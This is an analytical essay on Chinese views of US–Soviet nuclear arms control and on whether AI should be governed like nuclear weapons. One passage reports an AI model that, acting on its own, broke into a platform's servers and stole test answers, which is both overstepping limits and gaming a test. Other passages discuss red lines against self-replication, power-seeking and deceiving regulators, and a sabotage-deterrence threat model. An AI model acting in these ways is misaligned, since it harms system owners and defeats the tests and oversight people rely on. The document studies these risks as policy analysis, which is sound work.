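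The US Constitution requires two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty, and presidents have made concessions to win those votes. To win Jackson's support for SALT I, Nixon promised to purge the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. Its staff fell from 219 to 162 in about seven months, and by early 1974 only four of its 17 senior officials remained. Other presidents promised money for new nuclear weapons. Wu also thinks that when a president signs an agreement with an enemy, the public trusts him more if he has a reputation as a hawk. China should therefore expect any American treaty to come with a weapons program, and it might find a Republican president easier to deal with.

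Wu says less about bargaining inside communist governments, but he describes how secrecy hampered Soviet diplomats. During SALT I the Soviet Union provided no data about its own forces, so both delegations used American figures and code names for Soviet missiles. When the American delegate General Royal Allison produced a map of Soviet missile sites, General Nikolai Ogarkov took him aside and asked him not to do it again, because the civilians on the Soviet side were not cleared to see such information.

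Chinese diplomats could face the same difficulty if, as Zhao says, many senior officials do not know their own government's nuclear strategy. Wu recommends common rules on classification for the Chinese departments that handle publicity, secrecy, intelligence and military operations, though he does not make the comparison directly.

### How fear produces unnecessary weapons

Wu concludes that building weapons and limiting them are both ways to serve the national interest. Too many weapons burden the economy and alarm other countries, while a country that concedes too much in a treaty can also end up less safe. The right choice depends on the rival's intentions. Compromise looks like weakness to a rival that wants to expand at any cost, but restraint and communication work better with one that mainly wants to keep what it has. Wu admits that judging these intentions is the hardest part.

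Governments tend to assume the worst, and Wu's examples show how badly they can be wrong. In 1960, American intelligence predicted that the Soviet Union would have 140 to 200 intercontinental missiles the following year. Satellites later showed that it had only 10 to 25, so even the lowest forecast was more than five times the actual number. The United States also feared that the new "Tallinn" air defense system near Leningrad could shoot down ballistic missiles. Partly in response, it developed missiles with several warheads and assigned more than 100 extra warheads to Tallinn and Moscow's missile defenses, so in a nuclear war these defenses would have brought far more destruction on Moscow.

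Both examples support Wu's case for openness, but neither shows that better information is enough. Satellites corrected the first mistake without Moscow's help. In the second case, the United States learned that Tallinn was not a missile defense system but still kept the weapons it had developed, because the military liked them.

Wu nevertheless thinks that well-designed transparency and verification matter more than the number of weapons a treaty removes. In July 2010 seven former commanders of American nuclear forces told senators that New START's inspections would provide information about Russia that satellites could not. The US Senate had doubted that anyone could verify two treaties from the 1970s that limited underground nuclear explosions to 150 kilotons, so in 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union measured each other's explosions. They then wrote stricter verification rules,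 and the treaties took effect in 1990.

Wu says that arms control mostly results from better relations, but that an agreement can then steady the relationship. He also values negotiations that fail to produce an agreement, and calls the long US–Soviet talks "the anchor of stability" between the two countries. Critics of Beijing would be less impressed by such talks. In *Newsweek*, Feng accuses China of perfecting the art of "talking for the sake of talking". Wu's argument is more convincing when the parties have something to disclose, as the seven commanders believed Russia did.

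### Wu's advice to the Chinese government

Wu wants China to be much more open about its nuclear forces. As in his 2016 chapter, he favors publishing a rough warhead total and publicizing missile tests. He also suggests naming every type of nuclear missile. Under his rule of "strategic transparency and tactical ambiguity", China would keep technical details and operating procedures secret. He does not recommend the inspections in US–Russian treaties, because China relies on hiding and moving its missiles.

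He also wants the government and the military to design their own arms control proposals before they need them. China could then fit its new weapons to the limits it hopes to negotiate, and would not have to respond to an American draft. A Chinese plan would need to cover missile defense, stored warheads, short-range nuclear weapons and the relationship between nuclear and other strategic weapons. In the meantime, Wu suggested, Chinese experts could watch American and Russian inspectors at work if the host country agreed. The end of New START has removed that opportunity, at least for now.

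Wu combines these proposals with a defense of Chinese tradition. He wants China to hold firmly to its view that nuclear weapons exist to resist blackmail, and to keep an "efficient and effective" force at low readiness. But he also asks his readers to overcome their "fear and resistance towards arms control". He thinks arms control should do more than protect China's own buildup.

China has followed this advice only in part:

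| Wu's advice in 2021 | China's conduct by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish the approximate number of warheads | Has published no figure |
| Name every type of nuclear missile | Displayed several types at a parade in 2025 |
| Announce most tests of long-range missiles | Notified Washington and Paris before a test in 2024 |
| Hold talks with Washington at all levels | Last met officially on nuclear arms control in 2023; promised a new dialogue in 2026 |
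| Prepare arms control proposals early | Circulated a draft no-first-use treaty in 2024 |
| Keep to the tradition of a small force | Went from about 350 warheads in 2020 to about 620, by outside estimates |

None of this proves that Wu had any effect. Beijing had already drafted a no-first-use treaty in 1994, and it may parade missiles more for deterrence or prestige than for reassurance. It has not changed its position on the warhead total, which would matter most to American planners.

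### Cyber, space and AI

Wu mentions artificial intelligence only in his opening paragraph, together with cyber and space technology. He says all three have widened the study of strategic stability, and that the major powers urgently need a way to regulate their competition and avoid an arms race. He also warns about interactions between nuclear and other technologies, for example a cyberattack on the systems that control nuclear weapons. But he never asks which of his Cold War lessons would work for AI, so his article is weak support for an AI treaty modeled on SALT.

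Wu's few remarks about cyber and space concern failed attempts at restraint. In 2015 China and the United States reportedly came close to promising not to attack each other's critical infrastructure in peacetime, but no agreement followed. In space, where a Chinese anti-satellite test in 2007 alarmed Washington, Wu says it is the United States that rejects substantive limits and accepts only transparency and confidence-building measures. He adds that Washington wants to restrict China's conventional missiles without saying what it would give in return.

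Other Chinese scholars have applied US–Soviet theory to AI more directly. In *美国军备人工智能化对中美战略稳定的冲击*, Ding Yi and Jiang Tianjiao (2025) apply the two standard tests of strategic stability to the American military's use of AI. They argue that it could encourage a preemptive nuclear strike or speed up escalation in a crisis, and could start a new arms race in which each country knows less about the other's weapons. They want China to greatly improve its own AI-enabled forces while promoting international rules and looking for common ground with the United States. Their advice resembles Wu's view that building and limiting weapons can serve the same interest. Ding and Jiang present only the American program as the cause of instability, which an American reader might reasonably question.

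### Liu Chong and the dispute over mutual vulnerability

Unofficial talks have shown how far apart the two countries are on the basic concepts of arms control. In March 2024, Chinese and American scholars met in Shanghai for their first in-person Track II nuclear dialogue since the pandemic. That September, Liu Chong, who runs the security institute at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a state think tank, described the meeting in the Chinese magazine *World Affairs*. The newsletter Sinification published a translation as *CICIR's Liu Chong on US-China Nuclear Talks*. Liu came away thinking that earlier understandings were weakening and that the two sides disagreed more about basic facts.

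The most important dispute concerned mutual vulnerability. American participants used to say that the United States could accept its vulnerability to China but would not announce this. In Shanghai, a well-known American scholar, whom Liu does not name, took a narrower position, saying that the United States could tolerate retaliation with a few Chinese warheads but not with dozens or hundreds, which would be an "existential threat".

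The distinction matters because China may be crossing this line. In the earlier illustration of missile defense, if China started with 400 warheads, roughly what it now has for its intercontinental missiles, about 30 would arrive after an American first strike. If its assumptions are even roughly right, China already had good reason to think it no longer had the kind of vulnerability the American scholar was describing.

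According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), many Chinese nuclear experts accept the Western idea that mutual vulnerability reduces the risk of both an arms race and nuclear use in a crisis. Liu applies that idea to China's buildup. He says the Americans equate stability with the current balance of forces, which any Chinese expansion would upset, while the Chinese judge a new weapon by whether it makes a first strike more or less attractive. He argues that a larger Chinese force would give the United States less reason to strike first and would not make China more likely to do so. If Washington still objects, Chinese scholars suspect that it wants to keep the option of attacking China's nuclear forces, or of threatening to.

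Liu has a strong argument, since he uses the same theory that American strategists taught the Soviet Union. But the United States has also promised to defend allies in Asia, and a president may be less willing to risk war for them if China could destroy dozens of American cities in reply. American experts can therefore oppose the buildup without planning a surprise attack. This doesn't fully answer Liu, because the United States would still be relying on a nuclear advantage to influence China in a crisis, which he calls coercion.

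His reasoning also sets no upper limit on the Chinese arsenal. It would justify 6,000 warheads as easily as 600, although a force of 6,000 could threaten American missile silos and would no longer look purely retaliatory. Wu and Liu both need to address this problem if they want Americans to accept the buildup as stabilizing.

### Arms control without disarmament

Some of the Americans in Shanghai said that China could not keep modernizing its nuclear forces while refusing to negotiate. The Chinese replied that arms control need not mean disarmament. Liu says the main aim of arms control is to reduce nuclear risks, and that agreements without cuts may be more useful at present. He cites China's work in the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review process and its proposals on no first use as evidence that it takes part in arms control.

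He also credits China with initiating the January 2022 statement in which the five recognized nuclear powers affirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. The Arms Control Association traces that sentence to Reagan and Gorbachev, who first endorsed it in 1985. China has thus adopted at least one product of US–Soviet diplomacy, and the Shenzhen declaration repeated the sentence.

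Liu is right about the definition. But in a more recent essay, *Why Isn't China Interested in Nuclear Risk Reduction?* (2025), Wu acknowledges that China's "persistent reluctance" to discuss practical measures that would fit that definition, such as missile launch notifications, has puzzled many observers. Wu calls limits on Chinese forces unrealistic for now, because China is still far behind, but these measures require no cuts. China's reluctance to discuss them makes it harder for Liu to blame the deadlock on American demands for disarmament.

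Finally, Liu argues that rivals can share a way of analyzing weapons even when they distrust each other. He says the United States and the Soviet Union would probably not have signed the treaties on missile defense and intermediate-range missiles without their shared theory of strategic stability. He thinks China and the United States could develop a shared framework too. Without one, each will interpret the same events differently and prepare for the worst.

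Cameron's history of the START talks shows that Washington and Moscow signed a treaty even though they meant different things by "strategic stability." This weakens Liu's claim that agreement depends on a common theory, but it helps his larger purpose, because China and the United States might be able to agree on particular measures before they settle what mutual vulnerability means.

The scholars in Shanghai disagreed about how AI, hypersonic weapons, and space and cyber capabilities would affect strategic stability. But they generally agreed that such technologies could speed up a crisis and make it harder to control.

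### What Wu changed by 2025

Wu developed his argument further in *Keeping Pace with the Times* (2025), an article for the American journal *International Security*. In 2021 he had drawn lessons from US–Soviet practice, but now he warned against assuming that the theory behind it applies everywhere. Washington and Moscow feared that mutual suspicion could start a war neither wanted, so they gave priority to reducing that risk. China was much weaker and focused on building a force that could survive. Its arms control policy protected that effort and kept it secret.

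In the shorter essay, Wu says that this tradition now has to change, and that China should come to see arms control as a shared interest among nuclear powers through "nuclear learning". He took the term from the American political scientist Joseph Nye, who distinguished between finding better means to an existing goal and reconsidering the goal itself. Wu is asking China to reconsider the goal. He thinks Chinese experts can learn from the Cold War and from the war in Ukraine.

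Wu also gives the United States a larger role in bringing this about. He writes that Chinese strategists are unlikely to see risk reduction as a common interest until they believe their forces can survive a first strike. He therefore thinks Washington should accept mutual vulnerability and show restraint in both offensive weapons and missile defense. Rust agrees that the United States should acknowledge this vulnerability, which he calls "a fact anyway". But American planners want reassurance from China before they restrain their own programs, and Wu's account implies that China will offer it only afterward.

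### Influence on policy

Unofficial dialogues are the main way for scholars like Wu and Liu to reach people with power. Wu says these dialogues have trained young Chinese experts since the 1980s and have given officers from China's missile force who attended some experience of international nuclear discussions. He regrets that the Pentagon stopped supporting the Track 1.5 meetings in 2019 because official talks had made no progress. Other channels have survived. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences (2026) reports on a Track II meeting in July 2025, and NTI, an American nonprofit, took former senior US officials to Beijing in 2026 to discuss accidental and unauthorized nuclear use.

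These scholars form a small circle. According to *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*, its author, Jiang Tianjiao, has attended several Track II dialogues and belongs to the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association. Liu sits on the association's council. The Brookings author, a Chinese specialist, says that scholars who study strategic stability in the nuclear sense have a narrower academic influence than those who use the term more broadly.

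Xi Jinping has used "strategic stability" in the broader sense, to describe relations as a whole rather than each side's ability to retaliate. In May 2026 he proposed that China and the United States call their ties a "constructive strategic stability relationship", and Trump agreed, according to CISS's *Da Wei Publishes Article in Contemporary International Relations* (2026). Eight days later CISS announced that its director had published an article to help explain the concept, so in this case the scholars were following Xi.

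Official documents fit Wu's description of Chinese policy better than they fit his advice. UTS (2025), an analysis from an Australian university, finds that the tradition he describes influenced China's arms control white paper of November 2025. The Toda Peace Institute's *China's Expanding Arms Control Agenda* concludes that Beijing avoids commitments on transparency and on the size of its nuclear forces. Officials also speak negatively of the Cold War, whose history Wu recommends studying. In October 2026 China's disarmament ambassador called "the Cold War mentality" the main reason for the worsening security environment, Xinhua reported.

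State media have also drawn a harsher lesson from the same negotiations. In January 2026 an opinion piece on Huanqiu, the Chinese-language website of the *Global Times*, said Washington had agreed to talk only because Soviet forces had grown too strong for it to gain a decisive advantage. It said the United States used arms control to restrict others while developing its own weapons. Wu describes the superpowers' bargaining in much the same way, but he treats it as normal behavior that China can learn. In March the *People's Daily* ran a commentary under a headline saying that China would not fall into an American arms control "trap", according to Tracking People's Daily's *China's 2026 Legislative Agenda* (2026).

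Still, Jiang (2026) shares Wu and Liu's interest in learning from the US–Soviet negotiations. He writes in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the superpowers built their nuclear rules "to safeguard their hegemonic status while averting global catastrophe", but he wants China, Russia and the United States to hold bilateral dialogues on transparency and new technology. Three months later the three presidents promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. There is no evidence that Jiang or any other scholar brought this about, but these scholars would be useful if the talks took place, since few others in China have studied how to conduct them.

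Good relations between scholars do not bind American officials either. Wu once wrote a Defense One article with the American strategist Elbridge Colby, arguing that seeking strategic stability could help their countries avoid a nuclear arms race. Colby is now the Pentagon's policy chief. According to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), he wants "rationally employable, limited options" for managing nuclear escalation in a war between great powers. That would sound to Liu like the coercion Chinese scholars fear.

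## Chinese answers to the comparison of AI with nuclear weapons

Wu and Liu write mainly about nuclear weapons, but other Chinese authors have responded to the American idea of managing AI the way the United States and the Soviet Union managed those weapons. Most reject the comparison, although some have also signed statements or proposed institutions that draw on it.

### Zheng Yongnian's reply to Kissinger

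Zheng Yongnian, a well-known Chinese political scientist, gave one of the most direct replies in an interview soon after the first official US–China talks on AI in May 2024. In the interview, translated in Geopolitechs' *Zheng Yongnian*, he agrees with much of Henry Kissinger's reasoning. He accepts that the threat of mutual destruction forced Washington and Moscow to negotiate, and he thinks AI could change the world order more than nuclear weapons have. But he hopes US–China talks on AI will not become a new "nuclear weapons negotiation".

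Nuclear weapons mostly serve as a deterrent and stay out of ordinary life, he says, while people deal with AI every day. He argues that both countries would suffer if AI became purely a tool of strategic competition. This is a good argument against a ceiling on all AI, which would also restrict hospitals and factories, but a weaker one against banning a few dangerous uses. Chemicals are part of daily life too, yet the Chemical Weapons Convention bans the weapons while allowing the civilian industry to operate. China already accepts inspections of civilian plants under that treaty.

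Zheng also says that AI spreads easily, and that neither country can completely keep out the other's AI. He is right about finished models, especially those whose developers publish the weights. The computing power needed to train the most advanced models is much more concentrated. According to The Economist's *AI creates a fearsome cold-war-style dilemma*, the United States and China have 90 percent of it between them. An agreement could cover a model while only a few organizations can build it, but would have much less effect after one of them publishes it.

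Zheng's last objection is that US–Soviet talks produced only a cautious "cold peace", whereas he wants China and the United States to learn from each other. He compares technology to a car, which needs both an engine and brakes. He says the United States has built a powerful engine but has almost no federal regulation to act as brakes, while China is good at brakes and should now work on its engine.

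This division of labor was already less clear by May 2026, when the Trump administration was considering government vetting of new models. Zheng also asks for a friendlier relationship than Washington and Moscow ever had. He warns that American efforts to restrict China's AI could lead to something like the nuclear arms race. If mutual learning proves impossible, a cold peace would be better than such a race.

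### The scholarly case against the analogy

Su Ruolin and Jia Kai of Shanghai Jiao Tong University wrote the most detailed Chinese critique, *跨越核技术类比陷阱* ("Beyond the trap of the nuclear analogy", 2025). They treat Kissinger and Graham Allison as the leading advocates of the comparison. They also say that UN Secretary-General António Guterres borrowed the two men's view when he called for an AI agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, but he made that call in July 2023, three months before Kissinger and Allison's article *The Path to AI Arms Control* appeared, so the article cannot have been his source.

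Su and Jia say people compare AI with nuclear weapons because both seem revolutionary. That shows only that each stands out from the other technologies of its own time, not that the two are alike. Su and Jia find three differences between them that matter for control.

One difference between AI and nuclear weapons is how the technology spreads. Su and Jia borrow a contrast from Denis Hayes, an organizer of the first Earth Day in 1970, who thought nuclear technology needed central control while solar power suited loose, self-organized management. They liken AI to solar power. They also cite Jeffrey Ding's work on why a new technology changes the balance of power only after it has spread through an economy. Electrification, for example, took about 50 years to raise productivity. Strict controls on AI could therefore delay most of its benefits.

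The solar comparison fits the use of AI better than the making of the most advanced models, since a family can put a panel on its roof but cannot assemble 16,000 specialized chips. Su and Jia themselves recommend controlling the components that allow AI to spread instead of the finished products. Chips are the easiest of those components to count, and American proposals already start with them. Su and Jia still argue that export controls and other traditional methods cannot fully contain AI.

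AI and nuclear technology also differ in what regulators know. Regulators understand the danger of nuclear technology but may not know where all the technology is, which Su and Jia call "information asymmetry". With AI they face "shared ignorance", because neither they nor developers can predict what will go wrong or where. Rivals therefore have no agreed threshold for danger.

This is a serious objection to treaties built on fixed numbers, and also a reason for governments to tell each other about accidents. The Accidents Measures Agreement of 1971 required Washington and Moscow to notify each other if their early warning systems detected unidentified objects, so they had agreed to report things they did not yet understand.

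The third difference is that nuclear control relied on a central authority, while rules for AI come from many governments and organizations that disagree about methods. Su and Jia do not expect these differences to disappear. They suggest learning from the internet, electricity or food safety, and compare AI to aspartame and polyethylene, which are ingredients of many other products.

They also object to treating China as the new Soviet Union. They describe the Cold War as a largely zero-sum contest between two blocs with few economic ties, whereas the United States and China depend on each other in a world with several powers. But they also say that the nuclear powers shared an interest in preventing proliferation despite their rivalry. So even the Cold War was not entirely zero-sum. Economic interdependence is a better argument against trying to isolate China than against negotiating with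 it.

Su and Jia argue that if an AI treaty were modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries that are behind in AI would remember how the nuclear treaty restricted latecomers and might race to build what they could before the rules took effect. China's nuclear testing in 1996 supports this, since it continued until less than two months before China signed the test ban. Long public negotiations over a limit on AI could have the same effect.

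Another of their arguments has become weaker. Su and Jia observed in 2025 that the Cuban missile crisis had pushed governments toward nuclear controls, and that AI had produced no such crisis. In an October 2026 article for the state newspaper *Guangming Daily*, *推动全球人工智能治理制度构建*, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University cites an incident in July in which a foreign AI model, acting on its own, broke into an open-source platform's servers and stole the answers to a test. This was far less dangerous than the missile crisis, but people who warn about AI can now cite a real AI incident as well as history.

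Su and Jia's critique applies more to an international agency for AI than to what Kissinger and Allison proposed for the near term. Kissinger and Allison also said that AI differs from nuclear weapons, and they mainly asked Xi Jinping and Joe Biden to talk. Su and Jia suspect some American hawks of using the Cold War comparison to win support for a tougher China policy. The suspicion is reasonable, but rejecting the comparison can also be convenient, particularly for China, which has fewer advanced chips than the United States and many open models.

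### Nuclear power instead of nuclear weapons

The Economist sums up a common Chinese view of AI as "more nuclear power than nuclear weapon". Some people in the American technology industry think the first country to build a self-improving model could gain an enormous strategic advantage. Chinese experts more often see AI as a source of economic growth. If they are right, coming second would be disappointing but not fatal, and there would be less need for an arms treaty.

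However, the comparison with nuclear power does not lead to light regulation. Zhang Hongjiang, the founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI, said in 2024 that makers of nuclear plant equipment spend 95 percent of their research and development budget on safety. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, he wanted AI developers to spend at least 10 or 15 percent. Also in 2024, Xue compared AI with civil aviation and suggested global rules for the worst dangers and national rules for ordinary ones.

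These industries offer a different model of cooperation, based on common safety standards instead of limits on each country's strength. Such standards do not require rivals to be equally strong. But Ding told The Economist that they tend to gain real momentum only after a tragic accident, citing the Bhopal chemical disaster in 1984 and the Chernobyl meltdown in 1986.

The nuclear power comparison also leaves out military AI. A power station is of little use in attacking another country, but the same AI model may be able to help a company find flaws in its software and an army exploit flaws in an enemy's. Safety standards for civilian products would not help either government find out what the other's army was doing with AI.

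### The charge of Cold War thinking

Chinese officials and scholars often accuse Washington of approaching AI with a Cold War mentality. Liao Fan, who heads the world economics and politics institute of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, did so in a September 2026 *Guangming Daily* article, *向上向善，携手推进全球人工智能治理*. He blames "Cold War thinking" for exclusive technology blocs and restrictions on chips and models, and says some countries want to turn a technical lead into a geopolitical bargaining chip.

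Yet Liao is willing to borrow from the Cold War himself. According to an English summary, ChinaTechNews' *Treat AI Like Nukes* (2026), he suggests exploring mechanisms inspired by nuclear non-proliferation to monitor AI misuse and share information about it. He also wants China and the United States to establish clear red lines and keep communication channels open. He objects to blocs and exclusion, but not to rivals negotiating. These were one scholar's suggestions in a state newspaper, although the summary's headline presents them as a demand from Beijing.

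The Foreign Ministry made a similar charge five days later. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had just called on AI companies to slow their most advanced work, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei had argued that a Chinese lead in AI would endanger American national security. Spokesman Guo Jiakun replied that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper global governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026).

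Guo did not say whether he objected to the slowdown or to Amodei's remarks about China. The remarks seem more likely, since The Economist reports that Chinese diplomats have themselves raised "pausing" AI development. An American who combines a request for restraint with a warning about China makes it easy for Beijing to reject both.

### The United Nations and the two-power channel

China's official answer to the US–Soviet model is that all countries should help to make the rules, preferably at the United Nations. Its position has been fairly consistent:

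- **July 2023:** Ambassador Zhang Jun tells the Security Council that humanity must be able "to press the stop button at critical moments".
- **October 2023:** In its Global AI Governance Initiative, China supports UN discussions on an international institution to govern AI.
- **March 2024:** China and more than 120 other countries co-sponsor an American resolution on safe AI in the UN General Assembly.
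- **January 2025:** Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warns at Davos against "reckless competition among countries" and offers to discuss "robust rules" under the United Nations.
- **July 2025:** Premier Li Qiang calls for a global framework with broad consensus "as soon as possible".
- **July 2026:** Xi says that AI must always be under human control. The World AI Cooperation Organization, a Chinese initiative, opens in Shanghai.

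Most of these statements appear in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). MIRI, which also wrote the draft superintelligence treaty, wrote the memo to show that China is willing to cooperate. In the memo's quotations, Chinese officials support talks and rules, but none accepts a limit on training or foreign inspectors in Chinese data centers.

The preference for wide participation is much older than AI. In 1963 Beijing answered the three-power test ban by proposing a conference of all heads of government. Developing countries now have a reason to want a say. *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026), published in the Communist Party journal *Qiushi* under the byline Qing Yuan, cites World Bank figures showing that a few developed countries have 87 percent of large AI models and 91 percent of the industry's venture capital.

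The United Nations also suits China, which has a veto in the Security Council and many partners in the General Assembly. In talks with Washington alone, it faces a country with a stronger position in chips. The UN process can also be slow, which would give China time to catch up. China's concern for poorer countries may still be sincere, but acting on it through the UN requires Beijing to give up little.

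Some Chinese authors doubt that the United Nations can coordinate the world's work on AI. Qing Yuan condemns "club-style small circles" that bypass it, but admits that it has difficulty with this task. He says negotiating a technical standard often takes years. At a Beijing security conference in September 2026, Xie Siqiang of the army's Academy of Military Sciences called this a "speed deficit", saying that risks can spread in milliseconds while governments may take more than a decade to write rules, according to *补齐治理“速度赤字”让新兴技术向善而行*, a report by the state news site Guangming Online. He wants scholars to work out ideas in unofficial dialogues first, so that governments can negotiate from an existing consensus.

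Xie's criticism applies to the US–Soviet model too. Negotiating SALT II took most of the 1970s, and the treaty never entered into force. But the superpowers agreed to set up a hotline within a year of the Cuban missile crisis, so the speed of negotiations depends heavily on what governments are trying to agree on.

Xue proposes that standards bodies and research institutes handle technical questions, while "highly sensitive" ones go to talks between the major powers or in small groups. He advises the Chinese government, and *Guangming Daily* published his proposal, so Beijing evidently does not insist on an exclusive role for the United Nations. China and the United States had also held official talks on AI the month before.

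Chinese experts had said similar things in May 2026, around the time of the Beijing summit where Xi and Donald Trump agreed to start those talks. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* summarizes their views. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, the state think tank where Liu Chong works, argued that only China and the United States have the capacity, resources and convening power to bring others into an effective system. This is close to Kissinger and Allison's view that the two countries are the only AI superpowers.

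Cai Cuihong of Fudan University accepted bilateral cooperation on three conditions: both sides would share information, cooperation would be limited to serious risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control, and the arrangement would not become a closed club. She said China would refuse to be "folded passively" into rules the United States had written alone. Washington could meet most of these terms without giving up the bilateral format.

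### Fu Ying and John Allen

Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, has used arms control ideas without calling AI a new nuclear weapon. From October 2019 to October 2020, she and John Allen, a retired American general and then president of the Brookings Institution, led three unofficial meetings on military AI. They published separate essays about the meetings in *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI* (Fu and Allen, 2020).

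Allen made the Cold War comparison, writing that the United States and China need not repeat the brinkmanship that led Washington and Moscow to build ever-larger nuclear stockpiles. He wanted new norms and confidence-building measures before armies built AI into their plans, because they would be much less willing to give up a capability they already relied on.

Fu thought a complete ban on AI weapons would be hard to achieve and that militarization was "all but inevitable". She preferred applying existing international law and defining targets that such weapons must not attack. The Chinese participants proposed grading weapons on five levels, from semi-automated to fully automated, so that negotiators could specify how much human involvement each level needs.

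Such a scale could serve some of the purposes that warhead categories served in the US–Soviet treaties. It would be harder to check, because a software update could move a drone from one level to another without changing its appearance. Fu's essay contained no inspection plan. Fu also wanted "a very inclusive international governance committee", according to Sarah Zheng's South China Morning Post report *China-US relations*. She asked for official talks between China and the United States as well, and did not treat the two as alternatives.

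### Scientists who cite the Cold War

In March 2024 Fu signed a statement that does use the Cold War as a model. The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* came out of a Beijing meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series that brings together leading scientists. It declares that "international scientific and governmental coordination helped avert thermonuclear catastrophe" in the depths of the Cold War, and that humanity needs to coordinate again.

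The 24 signatories included Xue and Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua. Zhang Peng of Zhipu AI and Li Hang of ByteDance also signed, although neither had previously expressed much concern about the most advanced AI. AI Safety in China points out that their signatures did not commit their companies to anything.

The statement lists five things AI systems should not do:

1. Copy or improve themselves without explicit human approval and help.
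2. Unduly increase their own power and influence.
3. Substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction.
4. Carry out cyberattacks on their own that cause serious harm.
5. Consistently mislead their designers or regulators about whether they could cross the other four lines.

To enforce these lines, governments would register models and training runs above certain thresholds. A country could sell its AI abroad only if an international audit found that its regulations met a common standard. Developers would have to show that their systems were safe. Companies and public funders would spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety.

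The scientists adopted the idea that enemies can cooperate against a common danger, but not the US–Soviet method of limiting each side's arsenal. They wanted the same prohibitions for every country, which is closer to the 1963 test ban. Some of their demands would still be hard for Beijing to accept. Limiting the spread of the most dangerous technologies could conflict with its support for open models, and China has long been wary of foreign conditions on market access.

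The group went further at a later meeting in Venice. In Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, the participants call for an international body to coordinate AI safety authorities, with incident reporting and ways to verify compliance. Yao signed both this statement and the one from Beijing, according to *International Dialogues on AI Safety*.

The Safe AI Forum, then a project of the research organization FAR.AI, hosted the Beijing meeting with the Beijing Academy of AI, according to FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). The meetings may not represent Chinese scientists in general, because scientists who worry about catastrophe are more likely to attend. But the Chinese signatories include Yao and Xue, who are among the leaders of China's AI safety institute.

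So is Zeng Yi, who had already signed an international statement in 2023 that ranks the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In late April 2026, he and Xue spoke at an event in the US Capitol with Senator Bernie Sanders. Zeng said scientists had no practical way to keep superintelligence from posing a catastrophic risk. Xue said, "If one country is not safe, all of us are not safe." Both called for global efforts to regulate AI and even slow it down.

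Xue's remark resembles the idea of mutual vulnerability, but Washington and Moscow feared each other's retaliation, which is why rough equality mattered so much. With AI, Americans could suffer if a Chinese company lost control of a model, even if China was far behind and had no hostile intentions. A weaker country therefore has something to offer even without an arsenal, because it can make its own systems safer.

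Some in Washington doubt that this concern is genuine. Ryan Fedasiuk, a former Biden administration official, told The Economist that China expresses worry about AI safety "to make the Americans look bad". The magazine found that the documents for DeepSeek's V4 model left out safeguards common in American laboratories. Scientists like Zeng can be sincere even if Chinese companies do too little. In *Can China and the U.S. Work Together on Preventing Human Extinction?* (2026), Brian Wong of the University of Hong Kong suggests that the two countries assess risks together and cooperate against malicious users. Those steps would test whether China acts on its concerns, without requiring it to accept a limit.

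### The silence on deterrence by sabotage

Some Americans draw on nuclear deterrence as well as arms control. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, March 2025) proposed "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", under which any country that tried to dominate the world through AI would expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeded. The name refers to mutual assured destruction, an extreme form of mutual vulnerability.

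Published Chinese replies to this proposal are hard to find in Chinese or English, although it depends more on China's behavior than on any other country's. Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* restates the argument step by step, starting from the premise that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence. In this version, China would therefore attack American data centers, with cyberattacks or even missiles, to prevent that.

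Much depends on this premise. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose Chinese leaders think a successful attack on the data centers carries a 20 percent risk of a ruinous war. Waiting looks safer if they see a 5 percent chance that an American superintelligence would leave China equally ruined, but attacking looks safer if they put that chance at 50 percent. The proposal can work only if American leaders believe China's estimate is high.

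Chinese experts who see AI mainly as a source of growth would presumably choose a low number. Some writers in official publications have become more alarmed. Qing Yuan warns in *Qiushi* that AI might develop its own goals during an "intelligence explosion" and threaten human survival. But he presents this as a danger to everyone and does not say that the United States would use such a system to subdue China.

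The comparison with mutual assured destruction is also weak, because a saboteur would be striking an AI project that had not yet harmed anyone rather than retaliating for an attack. A closer precedent is the preventive military action that the Kennedy administration considered against China's nuclear program in 1963, which Chinese readers would have good reason to remember.

### Which differences matter

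The Chinese objections are strongest against permanent numerical limits. The core of a nuclear weapon always needs a certain amount of uranium or plutonium, but researchers keep finding ways to train AI with less computation. Suppose a dangerous model takes 10²⁵ operations to train today, and better methods cut that by two-thirds each year. The last column uses the draft treaty's figure for the speed of 16 H100 chips.

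| Years from now | Operations needed | Time on 16 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁵ | 19 years |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²³ | 37 weeks |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²² | 4 weeks |

At this hypothetical rate, after five years a cluster too small for the treaty's register could train the model in a month. Negotiators would have to either keep lowering the threshold until it covered ordinary companies or restrict research into better methods. The ABM Treaty worked for thirty years with fixed numbers, but a limit on AI training might work for only a few years. That could still be worthwhile if people used the time to make AI safer.

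A ban on particular actions would stay useful longer, since a rule against letting AI attack a power grid applies no matter how much computing the attack takes. Speakers from both countries have shown interest in this approach. *Harvard expert on behavioral arms control, China-US ties at Xiangshan Forum* (Xu, 2026), published by the state website China.org.cn, reports that at the Beijing conference where Xie spoke, Francesca Giovannini of Harvard called for rethinking arms control for technologies that cannot be counted like warheads. China has also generally preferred rules of behavior in nuclear diplomacy, but they are hard to verify.

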